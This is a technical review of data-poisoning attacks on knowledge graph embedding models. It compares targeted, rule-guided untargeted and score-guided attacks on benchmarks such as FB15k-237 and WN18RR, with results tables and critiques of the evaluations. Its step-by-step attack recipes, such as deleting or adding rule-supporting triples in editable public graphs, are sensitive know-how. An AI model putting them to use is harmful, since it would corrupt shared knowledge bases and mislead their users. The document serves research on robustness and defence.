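# Adversarial attacks on knowledge graph embeddings: untargeted damage and effects on downstream applications

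## What is a knowledge graph embedding, and what can an attacker do to one?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each written as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm). Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata are large public examples, and search engines, question-answering systems and recommenders use such graphs. People and programs fill them from the web and from user contributions, and the graphs all lack many true facts and contain some false ones.

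A knowledge graph embedding is a numerical version of the graph. An embedding model gives each entity and relation a vector, typically a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, and learns these vectors from the graph's triples so that simple arithmetic on them separates true facts from false ones. Programs can then compute with the graph and predict facts that nobody entered. Because the vectors are learned from the triples, an attacker who changes the triples also changes the vectors and whatever an application computes from them. In the survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo (2024) warn of manipulated answers in question answering and of recommenders that unfairly promote chosen items. However, most of the attacks they review target a single chosen fact.

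### Scoring, training and link prediction

An embedding model rates the plausibility of a triple with a scoring function. TransE, one of the oldest and simplest models, treats a relation as a step that leads from the head to the tail. Writing h, r and t for the three vectors, its score is

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

which is the distance between the point h + r and the place where t lies, with a minus sign so that closer means better. A perfect fit scores 0. DistMult multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products:

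f(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₖrₖtₖ

DistMult gives (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) the same score because the order of the factors does not change their product. This symmetry suits relations like "is married to" but not "born in", and attackers have exploited it. ComplEx uses complex numbers, so it can score the two directions differently. Models built on graph neural networks, such as R-GCN and CompGCN, compute an entity's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours in the graph.

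The graph contains only facts that its builders took to be true, so training needs false ones for contrast. The usual recipe takes a real triple, swaps its head or its tail for another entity, and treats the result as false. (Now and then such a triple is true and merely missing from the graph; training tolerates this.) A common loss function gives each real triple the label y = 1 and each generated one y = 0, squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ, and charges

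loss = −[y log σ(f) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(f))]

Training then adjusts all the vectors, step by step, to reduce the sum of these penalties. Some systems skip the sampling and compare each pair of head and relation with every entity at once. Their training target is a label vector, with a 1 for every entity that completes the pair to form a fact in the graph and a 0 for the rest.

To test a trained embedding, researchers hold back some true facts and have the model complete them, a task called link prediction. For (Albert Einstein, born in, ?), the model scores every entity in the graph and sorts them by score, and the evaluator records the rank of the correct answer. The evaluator then repeats the procedure with the head missing. Evaluators normally remove candidates that form other known facts, so that the correct answer isn't penalized for ranking below another correct one. Papers commonly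 report two kinds of summary figure. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all test cases, of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. Hits@10 is the share of test cases in which the correct answer ranks in the top ten, and Hits@1 is the share in which it ranks first.

A two-dimensional example shows how an attack can change these numbers. Let h = (1, 0) stand for Einstein, r = (0, 1) for "born in", t = (1, 1) for Ulm and t′ = (1.5, 1) for Munich, a rival candidate. TransE adds h and r to get (1, 1), which is exactly Ulm's vector, so Ulm scores 0 and ranks first, ahead of Munich at −0.5. Suppose poisoning moves h to (1.4, 0). The sum becomes (1.4, 1), which is 0.4 away from Ulm and only 0.1 away from Munich. Ulm falls to second place and its reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.5, although the vectors for Ulm, Munich and the relation have not changed.

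One false triple could produce that shift. Suppose that a single genuine fact about Einstein fits best when h is at (1, 0), and that the attacker adds a false fact, with a different relation and tail, that fits best when h is at (1.8, 0). If training penalises the squared misfit of both equally and the other vectors stay fixed, h settles halfway, at (1.4, 0). If nine genuine facts had fit best at (1, 0), the same false triple would have moved h only to (1.08, 0), and Ulm would still have ranked first. Real training is messier, but experiments repeatedly show that genuine facts dilute the effect of a false one.

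Hits@10 does not change in this example, because second place is still within the top ten. MRR is sensitive mainly to movement near the top of the list. A fall from first to second lowers a test fact's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from 50th to 100th lowers it by only 0.01.

### The two benchmark graphs

Most of the experiments use two graphs. FB15k-237 is a sample of general facts from Freebase. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings.

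| | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,541 | 40,943 |
| Relations | 237 | 11 |
| Training triples | 272,115 | 86,835 |
| Validation triples | 17,535 | 3,034 |
| Test triples | 20,466 | 3,134 |
| Training triples per entity | 18.7 | 2.1 |

The last row matters most for attacks. *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the measure of density. Each triple links two entities, so an average entity appears in about 37 training facts in FB15k-237 and about four in WN18RR. By the reasoning of the Einstein example, a single edit should do far more harm in WN18RR.

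Earlier papers used the predecessors of these two graphs, FB15k and WN18. WN18 still contains pairs of inverse relations, such as "has part" and "part of", so a model can often infer a test fact from its inverse in the training data. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) reports an MRR of 0.938 for DistMult on WN18, while *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.393 for DistMult on WN18RR. The two groups trained their models separately, but tuning does not explain a gap that wide, and attack results on the older graphs do not carry over directly to the newer ones.

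### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Data poisoning means changing the data from which a model learns. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and doctors the inputs that it meets in use. Let G be the original training graph, G′ the graph after the attacker's edits, and θ(G′) the vectors that training on G′ produces. The attacker's problem is then

choose G′ to maximise J(θ(G′)), subject to |G′ △ G| ≤ δ

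where |G′ △ G| counts the triples added and deleted, δ is the perturbation budget, and J measures how far the attacker has got towards the goal.

The problem is hard because it is nested, so the attacker has to retrain the model on the edited graph to learn the value of J for one candidate edit. There can also be millions of candidates. An attacker who wants to add a single triple with a given head to FB15k-237 can choose among 14,541 × 237 combinations of tail and relation, about 3.4 million. Deletion is easier because the attacker can only remove existing triples. Much of the technical work on these attacks goes into faster ways to estimate what retraining would do.

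J can express four quite different goals.

- Change one fact. For a target triple (h, r, t), J = −f(h, r, t), with the score computed from θ(G′). An attacker who wants the model to accept a falsehood drops the minus sign. This is the classic targeted attack.
- Lower overall accuracy. J = −MRR(T), where T is the whole set of test facts and the attacker cannot see it. This is an untargeted attack.
- Change an application's output. Let A be a program that uses the graph or its vectors, and let a* be the answer that the attacker wants for certain queries. J is the probability that A returns a*, averaged over those queries. If any wrong answer will do, J is simply the application's error rate.
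- Alter the graph while the application still performs well. Objective and constraint change places here. J is a measure of the difference between G and G′, and the attacker must keep the accuracy of A within a small margin ε of its original value.

The last goal is unusual among these because it leaves the application's accuracy good. If an attacker can reach it, good accuracy is no evidence that the facts in the application's graph are correct.

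Success at one goal is weak evidence of success at another. If a targeted attack moves one of the 20,466 test facts in FB15k-237 from first place to last, it has fully succeeded, but that change alone lowers MRR over the full test set by less than 0.0001. Conversely, a model can lose a tenth of its overall accuracy without any change in the particular answers a user asks for.

Papers also define an attacker's "budget" differently. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, count edits per target. They make one deletion for each of 100 target facts in WN18, or 100 out of 141,442 training triples. Zhao and colleagues use a share of the whole graph, from 5% to 25%, which is about 4,300 to 21,700 triples in WN18RR. Even if that many edits work, an attacker may not be able to make them unnoticed.

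### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker knows

Triples are the most exposed part of the system. Freebase accepted contributions from its users, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and anyone can edit Wikidata. Where software extracts triples from documents, an attacker can plant false text for the extractor to find instead of editing the graph.

Kapoor and colleagues treat the graph, the training labels and the learned vectors as three separate attack surfaces. Attacking the labels or vectors requires access to the training process, which is a much stronger assumption than a user account on a public wiki. When several organisations train embeddings jointly, keeping their graphs private and exchanging only updates to the vectors, a dishonest participant can send false updates. An attacker can also interfere with the queries sent to the finished system. ROAR, an attack by Xi and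 colleagues that Sharma and colleagues describe, combines this with adding false facts to the graph.

What an attacker knows about the victim model is separate from what the attacker can change. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's design and can read its learned vectors, but can influence them only through the training triples. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither the design nor the vectors. A common approach between the two is to train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, plan the attack on it, and hope that the edits also work on the victim. ROAR builds its surrogate model from a surrogate graph.

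"Black-box" usually means that the attacker has no access to the model, and it leaves open what the attacker knows about the data. The untargeted attack of Zhao and colleagues uses neither the victim model nor the test facts, but it reads the complete training graph. It is fair to assume an attacker can do this with a public graph, but much less so with a company's private one.

### Attacks on single facts, 2019 to 2021

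Two groups opened the subject in 2019. Zhang and colleagues worked in two steps. First they computed the direction in which to push the vector of, say, the target's head so that the target's score would fall fastest. Then they ranked possible edits by how much each would help the push. A fact (h, s, u) about that head is a good one to delete if it fits well where h lies now and badly where the attacker wants h to go, because such a fact is holding h in place. If ε is the desired shift and λ a weight, the benefit of deleting it is

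f(h, s, u) − λ f(h + ε, s, u)

and for additions the signs reverse. On WN18, one deletion per target cut TransE's MRR on 100 randomly chosen test facts from 0.39 to 0.11, against 0.36 for a random deletion. On the denser FB15k even four deletions per target only took it from 0.26 to 0.19. They also tried indirect edits, which change facts about a neighbour of the target entity and let the shift spread through training. These are harder to trace, and far weaker. Five indirect deletions per target took TransE on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.35, while the same number of random ones raised it to 0.44. When random edits move the figure by 0.05, a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence of anything.

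Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for the single fact whose addition or removal would most change a target's score after retraining. Their method, CRIAGE, considers only facts that share the target's tail and assumes that only the tail's vector moves, so it can estimate the movement with a first-order approximation instead of retraining. The estimates were accurate on two small graphs, where CRIAGE's ranking of candidate edits correlated at 0.94 or better with the ranking from actual retraining. Because there are millions of possible additions, they searched for the most damaging vector and trained a second network to translate it back into a head and a relation. The main test used YAGO3-10, a graph with more than a million training facts. Adding one false fact chosen by CRIAGE for each of the 5,000 test facts lowered DistMult's Hits@1 from 37% to 26.9%, while adding random false facts lowered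 it to 34.9%. On 100 test facts that the model had got right by the narrowest margins, Hits@1 fell from 100% to 49.3%.

In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) instead tried to make the model rank a decoy above the target. A decoy is a false triple (h, r, t′) that competes with the true triple (h, r, t). Adding the decoy itself would achieve nothing, because the evaluator removes known triples from the candidates, so they added facts from which the model would infer it. The simplest method uses symmetry. DistMult scores both directions of a relation alike, so adding (t′, r, h) also raises the score of (h, r, t′). Inversion uses a second, opposite relation, and composition uses a chain of two facts. Symmetry was the most effective of the three. On target facts that the clean model had ranked in its top ten, it cut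 DistMult's MRR from 0.90 to 0.57 on WN18RR and from 0.61 to 0.46 on FB15k-237. Composition backfired on TransE, raising its MRR on the WN18RR targets from 0.36 to 0.53, probably because the added chains helped the model with true and false facts alike.

*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), the same group's second paper that year, uses tools that normally serve to explain a model's predictions. These tools estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output, and the attacker deletes the top one. On DistMult, a version that needs very little compute did as well as the more demanding ones. It multiplies the three vectors of a triple position by position, without summing the result, and picks the neighbouring training triple whose product vector is closest in direction to the target's.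 The targets were 100 test facts that the clean model had ranked first, so MRR started at 1.00. On WN18RR, one deletion per target lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.25, while deleting a random neighbouring triple for each target lowered it only to 0.87.

On FB15k-237, the same attack lowered MRR from 1 to 0.56, but random deletions from anywhere in the graph, most of them nowhere near the targets, also lowered it to 0.68. Deleting a hundred of 272,115 triples can hardly matter, so most of the drop in the control must come from retraining, which changes the ranks slightly every time. The target facts were chosen because they ranked first, so they could only move down. The drop caused by the attack itself is therefore closer to 0.12 than 0.44. On WN18RR, the corresponding control stayed at 0.97, so the attack caused most of the damage there.

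### From single facts to wider damage

All four papers assume that the attacker knows which fact to attack, and nearly all of their methods use the victim model's vectors. Even the drop in accuracy across the whole YAGO3-10 test set came from 5,000 targeted edits by an attacker who had the full list of test facts.

Zhao and colleagues object to both assumptions. In an online recommender, nobody knows during training which pairs of users and items the system will later have to score, so an attacker has no list of targets. An attack that depends on the vectors of one model may also fail on another, and it may reveal a quirk of a model such as TransE rather than a weak point in the graph. Kapoor and colleagues add that someone who wants to disrupt a government chatbot that runs on a knowledge graph doesn't need it to give any particular wrong answer. Making it generally unreliable is enough,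 much as a denial-of-service attack disrupts a website.

The rank of a triple is also only indirectly related to what a user sees. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, deleting the triple that links James Cameron to *Titanic* may remove the film from the answer to a question about which of his films won an Academy Award. Whether an edit changes an answer in practice depends on how the application uses the graph, which link-prediction scores do not measure.

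The methods of 2019 to 2021 all start from the score or the vectors of a known fact and work backwards to the edits that would change its rank. An untargeted attack has no target fact to start from, so the attacker needs another way to tell which triples matter. Zhao and colleagues use logical rules mined from the graph, such as the rule that a person born in a city was born in the country where the city lies.

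## Which edits to the graph damage the whole model?

Zhao and colleagues introduced the untargeted task at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, in July 2024. Their attacker uses only the training graph, makes δ edits that are either all deletions or all additions, and introduces no new entities or relations. Rules can guide such an attack because they describe patterns that recur across the graph, and a triple that is part of strong patterns probably matters for many predictions.

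### Horn rules and their confidence

The rules in question are Horn rules, which have one or more conditions and a single conclusion. The standard example in the paper is

bornIn(X, Z) ∧ locatedIn(Z, Y) → bornIn(X, Y)

The variables X, Y and Z can stand for any entity, and ∧ means "and". The part before the arrow is the rule's body, and the part after it is the conclusion. Logicians call the conclusion the "head", which in this field also means the first entity of a triple. Grounding a rule means replacing its variables with entities so that the resulting triples are in the graph. Replacing X with Einstein, Z with Ulm and Y with Germany turns the body into (Einstein, bornIn, Ulm) and (Ulm, locatedIn, Germany), and the conclusion into (Einstein, bornIn, Germany). These three triples form a triangle.

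A rule's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliable the rule is. Classical rule miners calculate it by counting. For example, if a graph gives the birth city and that city's country (the rule's body) for ten people, and also directly gives the country of birth (the conclusion) for eight of them, the confidence is 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues use a neural rule learner, NCRL, which estimates confidence differently. It takes random walks through the graph and records the sequence of relations along each path. A recurrent network selects the pair of neighbouring relations that most plausibly combines into one relation and replaces the pair with a single vector. It repeats this until one vector is left, then compares that vector with the vectors of all the relations in the graph. Each relation's attention weight in this comparison is used as the confidence of the rule with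 that relation as its conclusion. Every relation gets some rules this way, including relations that follow no strong pattern.

### Which triples the attacker deletes

For each relation, the attacker keeps the 50 most confident rules that conclude it and grounds them in the training graph. If a triple t is the conclusion of a grounding of rule ρ, its contribution f(t, ρ) equals the rule's confidence, and otherwise it is 0. The influence of the triple is

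F(t) = Pool over all kept rules ρ of f(t, ρ)

where Pool is the mean or the maximum. The attacker then deletes the δ triples with the highest influence.

Under this formula, a triple scores points only as the conclusion of a rule. (Einstein, bornIn, Germany) scores points from the rule above, while the two triples about Ulm score nothing from it. Deleting a conclusion does damage even though a model that knows the rule could infer it from the other two triples, because the model has to learn the rule from complete triangles. In the example with ten people, deleting one conclusion lowers the counted confidence from 8/10 to 7/10. Deleting one of those eight people's birth cities instead removes a case from both counts, which lowers the confidence only to 7/9, or 0.78. Once all eight conclusions are gone, the graph contains no evidence that a birth city implies a birth country, and every test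 fact that depends on the pattern becomes harder to predict.

### What deletion did to seven models

The experiments cover FB15k-237 and WN18RR and seven models in three families. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx are "fact-based" models, which learn from one triple at a time. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks. RNNLogic and NCRL are rule-based models, which learn rules and apply them to fill in missing facts. Attack budgets range from 5% to 25% of the training triples. The main results use 10%, which is about 27,200 triples in FB15k-237 and 8,700 in WN18RR. The control is random deletion of the same number of triples, because any model gets worse when it loses a tenth of its data. The table gives Hits@10 in per cent.

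| Model | FB15k-237: clean | Random deletion | Rule-guided deletion | WN18RR: clean | Random deletion | Rule-guided deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 48.20 | 45.44 | 44.76 | 49.90 | 45.20 | 42.39 |
| DistMult | 40.40 | 38.53 | 37.45 | 52.94 | 48.28 | 44.94 |
| ComplEx | 43.04 | 41.01 | 40.15 | 55.82 | 51.16 | 47.42 |
| R-GCN | 42.68 | 40.38 | 39.65 | 42.49 | 38.88 | 35.53 |
| CompGCN | 53.30 | 49.42 | 49.22 | 53.80 | 48.42 | 44.31 |
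| RNNLogic | 48.52 | 45.31 | 38.09 | 52.49 | 46.62 | 36.34 |
| NCRL | 54.12 | 53.99 | 48.43 | 60.91 | 63.08 | 61.07 |

On FB15k-237, rule-guided deletion does little more damage than random deletion to the five models that are not rule-based. TransE loses 7.1% of its Hits@10 to rule-guided deletion and 5.7% to random deletion, so about four fifths of the damage comes from having less data. For CompGCN, that share is 95%. The attack looks even weaker when measured by MRR. Random deletion lowers CompGCN's MRR from 0.352 to 0.304, while rule-guided deletion lowers it only to 0.317. R-GCN's MRR also falls further under random deletion. TransE's MRR is nearly the same after random deletion (0.268) and rule-guided deletion (0.267).

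The attack works better on WN18RR. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx each lose about 15% of their Hits@10, compared with 8% to 9% under random deletion. The two graph neural networks lose 16% to 18%, compared with 8% to 10%. RNNLogic loses the most, 30.8% compared with 11.2%. The paper's text gives RNNLogic's loss of MRR as 20.97%, but the figures in its table, 46.44 before the attack and 32.88 after, work out to 29.2%.

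The attack clearly failed against NCRL on WN18RR. Hits@10 rose slightly after the attack and by more than two points after random deletion. Either NCRL does better on that graph with fewer triples, or its results vary by a couple of points between training runs. We can't tell which, because the tables give a single figure per setting with no measure of spread. TransE's results look steadier. On FB15k-237, it scored 45.44 after random deletion, and 45.45 and 45.38 after two other methods of choosing deletions. The attack left it at 44.76, so the difference is probably real, though small.

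### False rules and the triples they imply

For additions, the attacker starts from the other end of the list and takes the ten least confident of the learned rules for each relation. These are poor rules already, and the attacker makes them worse by replacing one relation in the body. The paper's example of a false rule is

studyIn(X, Z) ∧ locatedIn(Z, Y) → bornIn(X, Y)

according to which people were born in the country where they studied. Adding the false triple (James Cameron, bornIn, USA) gives a model evidence for it.

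The replacement relation can't be just anything. If hasJob takes the place of locatedIn in the original rule, then Z has to be both a birthplace and a person with a job, no entities fit, and the rule generates no triples. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how often two relations occur with the same entities:

cor(r → r′) = (number of entities that occur with both r and r′) / (number of entities that occur with r)

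Suppose 200 entities occur in locatedIn triples, and 150 of them also occur in capitalOf triples and none in hasJob triples. The correlation with locatedIn is then 0.75 for capitalOf and 0 for hasJob. The attacker swaps in the relation with the highest correlation, applies the altered rules to the graph, and draws δ of the triples they imply, in proportion to how common each relation is.

Much of the attack's strength comes from this matching. When Zhao and colleagues chose the replacement relation at random, the additions lowered TransE's Hits@10 on WN18RR only to 48.40, compared with 43.17 for the matched version. Even ordinary random false triples, which follow no rule and swap the head or tail of a true triple for an arbitrary entity, did more damage than the random-relation version, lowering Hits@10 to 47.13.

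The results for additions at 10% are as follows, again as Hits@10 in per cent.

| Model | FB15k-237: clean | Random addition | Rule-guided addition | WN18RR: clean | Random addition | Rule-guided addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 48.20 | 44.30 | 42.25 | 49.90 | 47.13 | 43.17 |
| DistMult | 40.40 | 40.89 | 38.26 | 52.94 | 51.55 | 47.65 |
| ComplEx | 43.04 | 43.71 | 41.27 | 55.82 | 54.48 | 52.41 |
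| R-GCN | 42.68 | 39.79 | 40.34 | 42.49 | 41.80 | 42.69 |
| CompGCN | 53.30 | 52.62 | 53.03 | 53.80 | 51.61 | 52.86 |
| RNNLogic | 48.52 | 47.93 | 47.46 | 52.49 | 50.03 | 42.73 |
| NCRL | 54.12 | 49.85 | 49.16 | 60.91 | 53.00 | 43.65 |

Random additions did more damage than the attack to both graph neural networks on both graphs, and R-GCN scored marginally better on WN18RR after the attack. Deletion did not hurt NCRL on WN18RR, but rule-guided additions reduced its Hits@10 there by 28.3%, compared with 13.0% for random additions.

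Zhao and colleagues conclude that most models, except TransE, withstand additions better than deletions. This holds for Hits@10, but on WN18RR additions lowered the MRR of all three fact-based models, and of NCRL, more than deletions did. Rule-guided additions cut DistMult's MRR from 0.393 to 0.244, a loss of 38%, while its Hits@10 fell by only 10%. The false triples apparently pushed many correct answers out of the first few places but not out of the top ten. ComplEx lost 26% of its MRR. Random additions left DistMult's MRR at 0.396. The drop in MRR would matter in an application that shows its users one answer, and Hits@10 largely misses it.

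### Why the model families differ

Rule-based models predict by applying rules, so an attack on the evidence for those rules harms them directly. Some of their losses also come from the experimental setup, in which NCRL is both a victim and the attacker's tool for finding rules. When NCRL is attacked, the surrogate and the victim are therefore the same model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the attacks with rules from RNNLogic, deletion raised NCRL's Hits@10 on FB15k-237 from 54.12 to 56.11, whereas deletion with NCRL's own rules had lowered it to 48.43. Deletion with either set of rules greatly reduced RNNLogic's performance.

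The choice of rule learner also changed the results for TransE, which uses no rules. On FB15k-237, the RNNLogic rules made deletion more damaging, with TransE scoring 42.76 instead of 44.76. On WN18RR, they made it less damaging than random deletion, with scores of 46.90 and 45.20 respectively. The attacker cannot see the victim model or the test facts, so it has no direct way to tell which learner will work better.

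Family averages hide differences between models. Zhao and colleagues conclude from these averages that rule-based models withstand deletion on WN18RR better than the others. At the 10% budget, however, the two rule-based models keep an average of 85% of their clean Hits@10, the same as the fact-based models. RNNLogic keeps 69% and NCRL keeps 100%.

Each deletion takes away an input that a graph neural network receives from a neighbour, and R-GCN's accuracy falls steeply as the deletion budget grows towards 25%. R-GCN withstood additions better than any other model across the range of budgets, perhaps because a false neighbour is one input among several true ones. Rule-guided additions connect entities that are already two steps apart, so they may add little information that the network had not already gathered from the neighbourhood, whereas a random false triple brings in an entity from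 anywhere in the graph. This could explain why random additions hurt these models more, but no experiment has tested it.

### Why TransE is weak against additions

TransE is the only model on FB15k-237 that loses clearly more Hits@10 to additions (12.3%) than to deletions (7.1%). Part of the explanation lies in how it represents rules. If the two body triples and the conclusion of a grounding all fit perfectly, then

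x + r₁ = z, z + r₂ = y and x + r = y, so r = r₁ + r₂

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an additive model such as TransE can express a chain rule entirely in its relation vectors, because the entities cancel out. If a false rule supplies hundreds of triples, they all pull the same three relation vectors towards the same false equation, which changes the score of every true fact with one of those relations. Random false triples pull in many directions, so their effects partly cancel.

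Zhao and colleagues looked at the relation vectors that TransE learned on FB15k-237. On the clean graph, relations about the same subject (films, people, music or places) had similar vectors. Deletion preserved that similarity, whereas addition clearly reduced it.

This can't be the full explanation. DistMult can also express a chain rule, using products instead of sums, yet its performance fell by only 5.3% on FB15k-237. Random additions, which follow no rule, lowered TransE's performance by 8.1% and slightly improved DistMult's. The rest of the difference probably comes from the geometry of the scoring function. In TransE, all the correct tails for a given head and relation have to lie near the single point h + r. Adding a false tail shifts that point and the vectors near it, so the true tails fit worse. DistMult can give high scores to many tails that lie far apart, so it can accommodate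 a false one more easily. Researchers have long known that TransE struggles with relations that link one entity to many, and a variant called TransH gives each relation its own projection of the entities to reduce the problem.

On WN18RR, TransE is less of an outlier. Additions cost it 24% of its MRR there, less than they cost DistMult or ComplEx.

### How much density explains

Both attacks generally did more damage on WN18RR, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to its sparser structure. This explanation is plausible, and random deletion also does more damage on WN18RR. But the two graphs differ in other ways, including the number of relations (11 against 237), and comparing only two graphs cannot separate the effects of these differences.

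Sparser graphs do not always suffer more from deletions. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tried six ways of choosing deletions on seven graphs and reported the most damaging one for each model. With a deletion budget of 10%, the six models lost between 19% and 25% of their MRR on UMLS, a small medical graph in which entities occur 97 times on average. They lost only 7% to 14% on NELL-995-h100, where entities occur five times on average.

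### Were the rival attacks given a fair test?

Since nobody had published an untargeted attack to compare with, Zhao and colleagues adapted targeted ones. Two of these, CosAttack and GradAttack, come from Bhardwaj and colleagues' work on instance attribution. CosAttack uses the model's scoring function to derive a vector for each triple, which for TransE is −(h + r − t). It then deletes the training triple whose vector is most similar in direction to the target's. GradAttack compares gradients instead, deleting the training triple that would push the model's parameters in the direction most similar to the target's. Without access to the test facts, Zhao and colleagues used randomly chosen training triples as targets. They took all the vectors and gradients from TransE, whichever model they were attacking.

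On WN18RR, both adapted attacks did less damage than random deletion to every model except NCRL. TransE's Hits@10 was 47.45 after CosAttack and 46.51 after GradAttack, compared with 45.20 after random deletion. Using another model's vectors cannot be the main reason, because the attacks on TransE used its own vectors and still did less damage than random deletion.

The choice of targets is a more likely cause. When the attacker targets a training triple and deletes its closest match, the target stays in the graph and carries much of the same information, so the model loses little. The original methods also search only among triples that share an entity with the target. If the adapted versions kept that restriction, they would have tended to delete facts about well-connected entities, which appear in many neighbourhoods. Random deletion more often removes one of the few facts about an obscure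 entity, which may do more damage in a graph as sparse as WN18RR. Zhao and colleagues did not test either mechanism.

The comparison fairly tests whether an attacker could reuse an existing targeted method with minimal changes. It is much weaker evidence of how well the ideas behind CosAttack or GradAttack could work without a list of targets. A stronger adaptation would hide a tenth of the training triples, train a surrogate on the rest and use the hidden triples as targets. These would at least resemble test facts, since the surrogate would have to predict them without having seen them.

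Another test compared the false rules with ComAttack, the version of the decoy attack that uses chains of two facts. It measured the damage to test facts that TransE ranks in its top ten, which are the facts targeted attacks usually go after. With the same number of added triples on FB15k-237, the false rules lowered TransE's MRR on these facts from 0.516 to 0.471, and ComAttack lowered it to 0.493. On WN18RR, the false rules lowered it from 0.415 to 0.370, and ComAttack lowered it to 0.397. But chains were a poor choice against TransE, since they had already backfired on it in the original experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues.

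### Later work

Later papers cite the rule-guided attack without rerunning it. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, say they could not compare against it directly because its code was not public. They compared their own score-guided edits with the random corruption of Kapoor and colleagues instead. They also object that the rule-guided attack needs a graph whose regularities fit a compact set of rules, and that learning and grounding the rules can become a bottleneck on large graphs. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, have a language model choose the edits and explain the choice, but they return to attacking known targets with one edit each. *RAG Safety* (2025) cites the attack as a sign that the meaning of a graph is easy to pollute, and examines language models that retrieve facts from graphs.

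*Mind The Margins* separately tests whether deletions or additions do more damage. In one set of experiments, the edits were chosen using surrogate models, with no access to the victim model. At a budget of 10%, the most damaging deletions lowered MRR more than the most damaging additions for all six models on both FB15k-237 and WN18RR. This included TransH, the relative of TransE, whose MRR on FB15k-237 fell by 11.9% with deletions and 7.7% with additions. These figures need some caution because each is the worst of six results and each configuration appears to have been run only once. For example, the losses of one model, Keci, on FB15k-237 were 44%, 23%, 38% and 61% at deletion budgets of 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%.

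Results for DistMult on WN18RR conflict. Memariani and colleagues found that deletions reduced its MRR by 30.6% and additions by only 3.4%. With the same budget, Zhao and colleagues found that deletions reduced it by 14.9% and additions by 37.9%. Memariani and colleagues added copies of true triples with the tail changed, whereas Zhao and colleagues added triples that jointly support false rules. If this difference explains the gap, false facts do far more harm when they form a consistent pattern. Differences in how the two groups trained DistMult could also account for part of the gap. Separating these explanations would require testing both kinds of addition on the same trained model.

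## Can a model's own scores show an attacker where to edit?

Zhao and colleagues used the graph's rules to look for important triples. An attacker might instead use the scores an embedding model gives its training triples, since a prediction service may return scores along with its answers. Memariani and colleagues tested two versions of this idea in 2026. *When Confidence Turns Against You*, a paper for the knowledge-engineering conference EKAW, ranks the triples by score alone. *Mind The Margins*, which appeared at the CIKM conference in November, measures how far each triple's score exceeds those of competing triples.

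### Ten bins of training triples

In the EKAW paper, the attacker can submit triples to a prediction service and read their scores, but cannot see the vectors or the training process. The attacker can also slip edits into the graph before its owners next retrain the model. The attack has four steps.

1. Score every training triple and sort the triples from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the list into ten bins of equal size, from Q1 (least plausible) to Q10 (most plausible).
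3. Pick one bin and draw triples from it at random until they fill the budget, which is 2%, 4% or 6% of the training set.
4. In each of these triples, replace the head, the relation or the tail with a random alternative.

Each edit replaces a true triple with one that is almost always false, so the graph stays the same size. With a 6% budget, the attacker corrupts 60% of the triples in the chosen bin, or about 16,300 of 27,200 in FB15k-237.

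Memariani and colleagues used scores from a surrogate model trained for 100 passes through the data, and no experiment queried a live service. Against a live service, the attacker might need a separate query for each of the 272,115 training triples in FB15k-237, and the scores would have to be comparable across queries. A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, but a service that rescales them so that the candidates for each query add up to 1 could change that order.

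The control is the random corruption of Kapoor and colleagues, which makes the same kinds of replacement in triples from anywhere in the training set. The five graphs are FB15k-237, WN18RR, UMLS, NELL-995-h100 and KINSHIP, a small graph of family ties. Five of the eight models have not yet been described in detail. RotatE treats a relation as a rotation. MuRE rescales the head's vector differently for each relation and then compares positions, much as TransE does. QMult, DualE and Keci extend DistMult's multiplication to more complex number systems.

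The experiments used six random seeds per setting, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the starting vectors. The paper gives a total of 9,792 experiments, which is more than this design needs. Each combination of graph, model and seed needs 34 runs: one clean run, plus ten bins and a control at each of three budgets. Five graphs would need 8,160 runs and six would need exactly 9,792, so the total may include a graph that the paper does not report.

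### How much the scores helped

Each table cell gives the percentage of MRR a model lost at the 6% budget, first to random corruption and then to the most damaging of the ten bins.

| Model | KINSHIP | UMLS | FB15k-237 | NELL-995-h100 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH | 5.9 / 20.6 | 9.1 / 12.4 | 4.4 / 6.3 | 11.5 / 15.0 | 10.2 / 13.8 |
| DistMult | 8.4 / 13.3 | 14.7 / 16.5 | 8.2 / 12.4 | 2.9 / 11.9 | 12.2 / 13.5 |
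| ComplEx | 9.8 / 12.5 | 14.9 / 16.9 | 6.6 / 11.8 | 6.3 / 13.9 | 17.2 / 25.8 |
| DualE | 11.1 / 13.1 | 15.9 / 19.0 | 5.5 / 8.8 | 4.3 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 44.5 |
| QMult | 10.1 / 14.1 | 15.3 / 18.6 | 5.1 / 7.7 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 11.1 / 13.8 |
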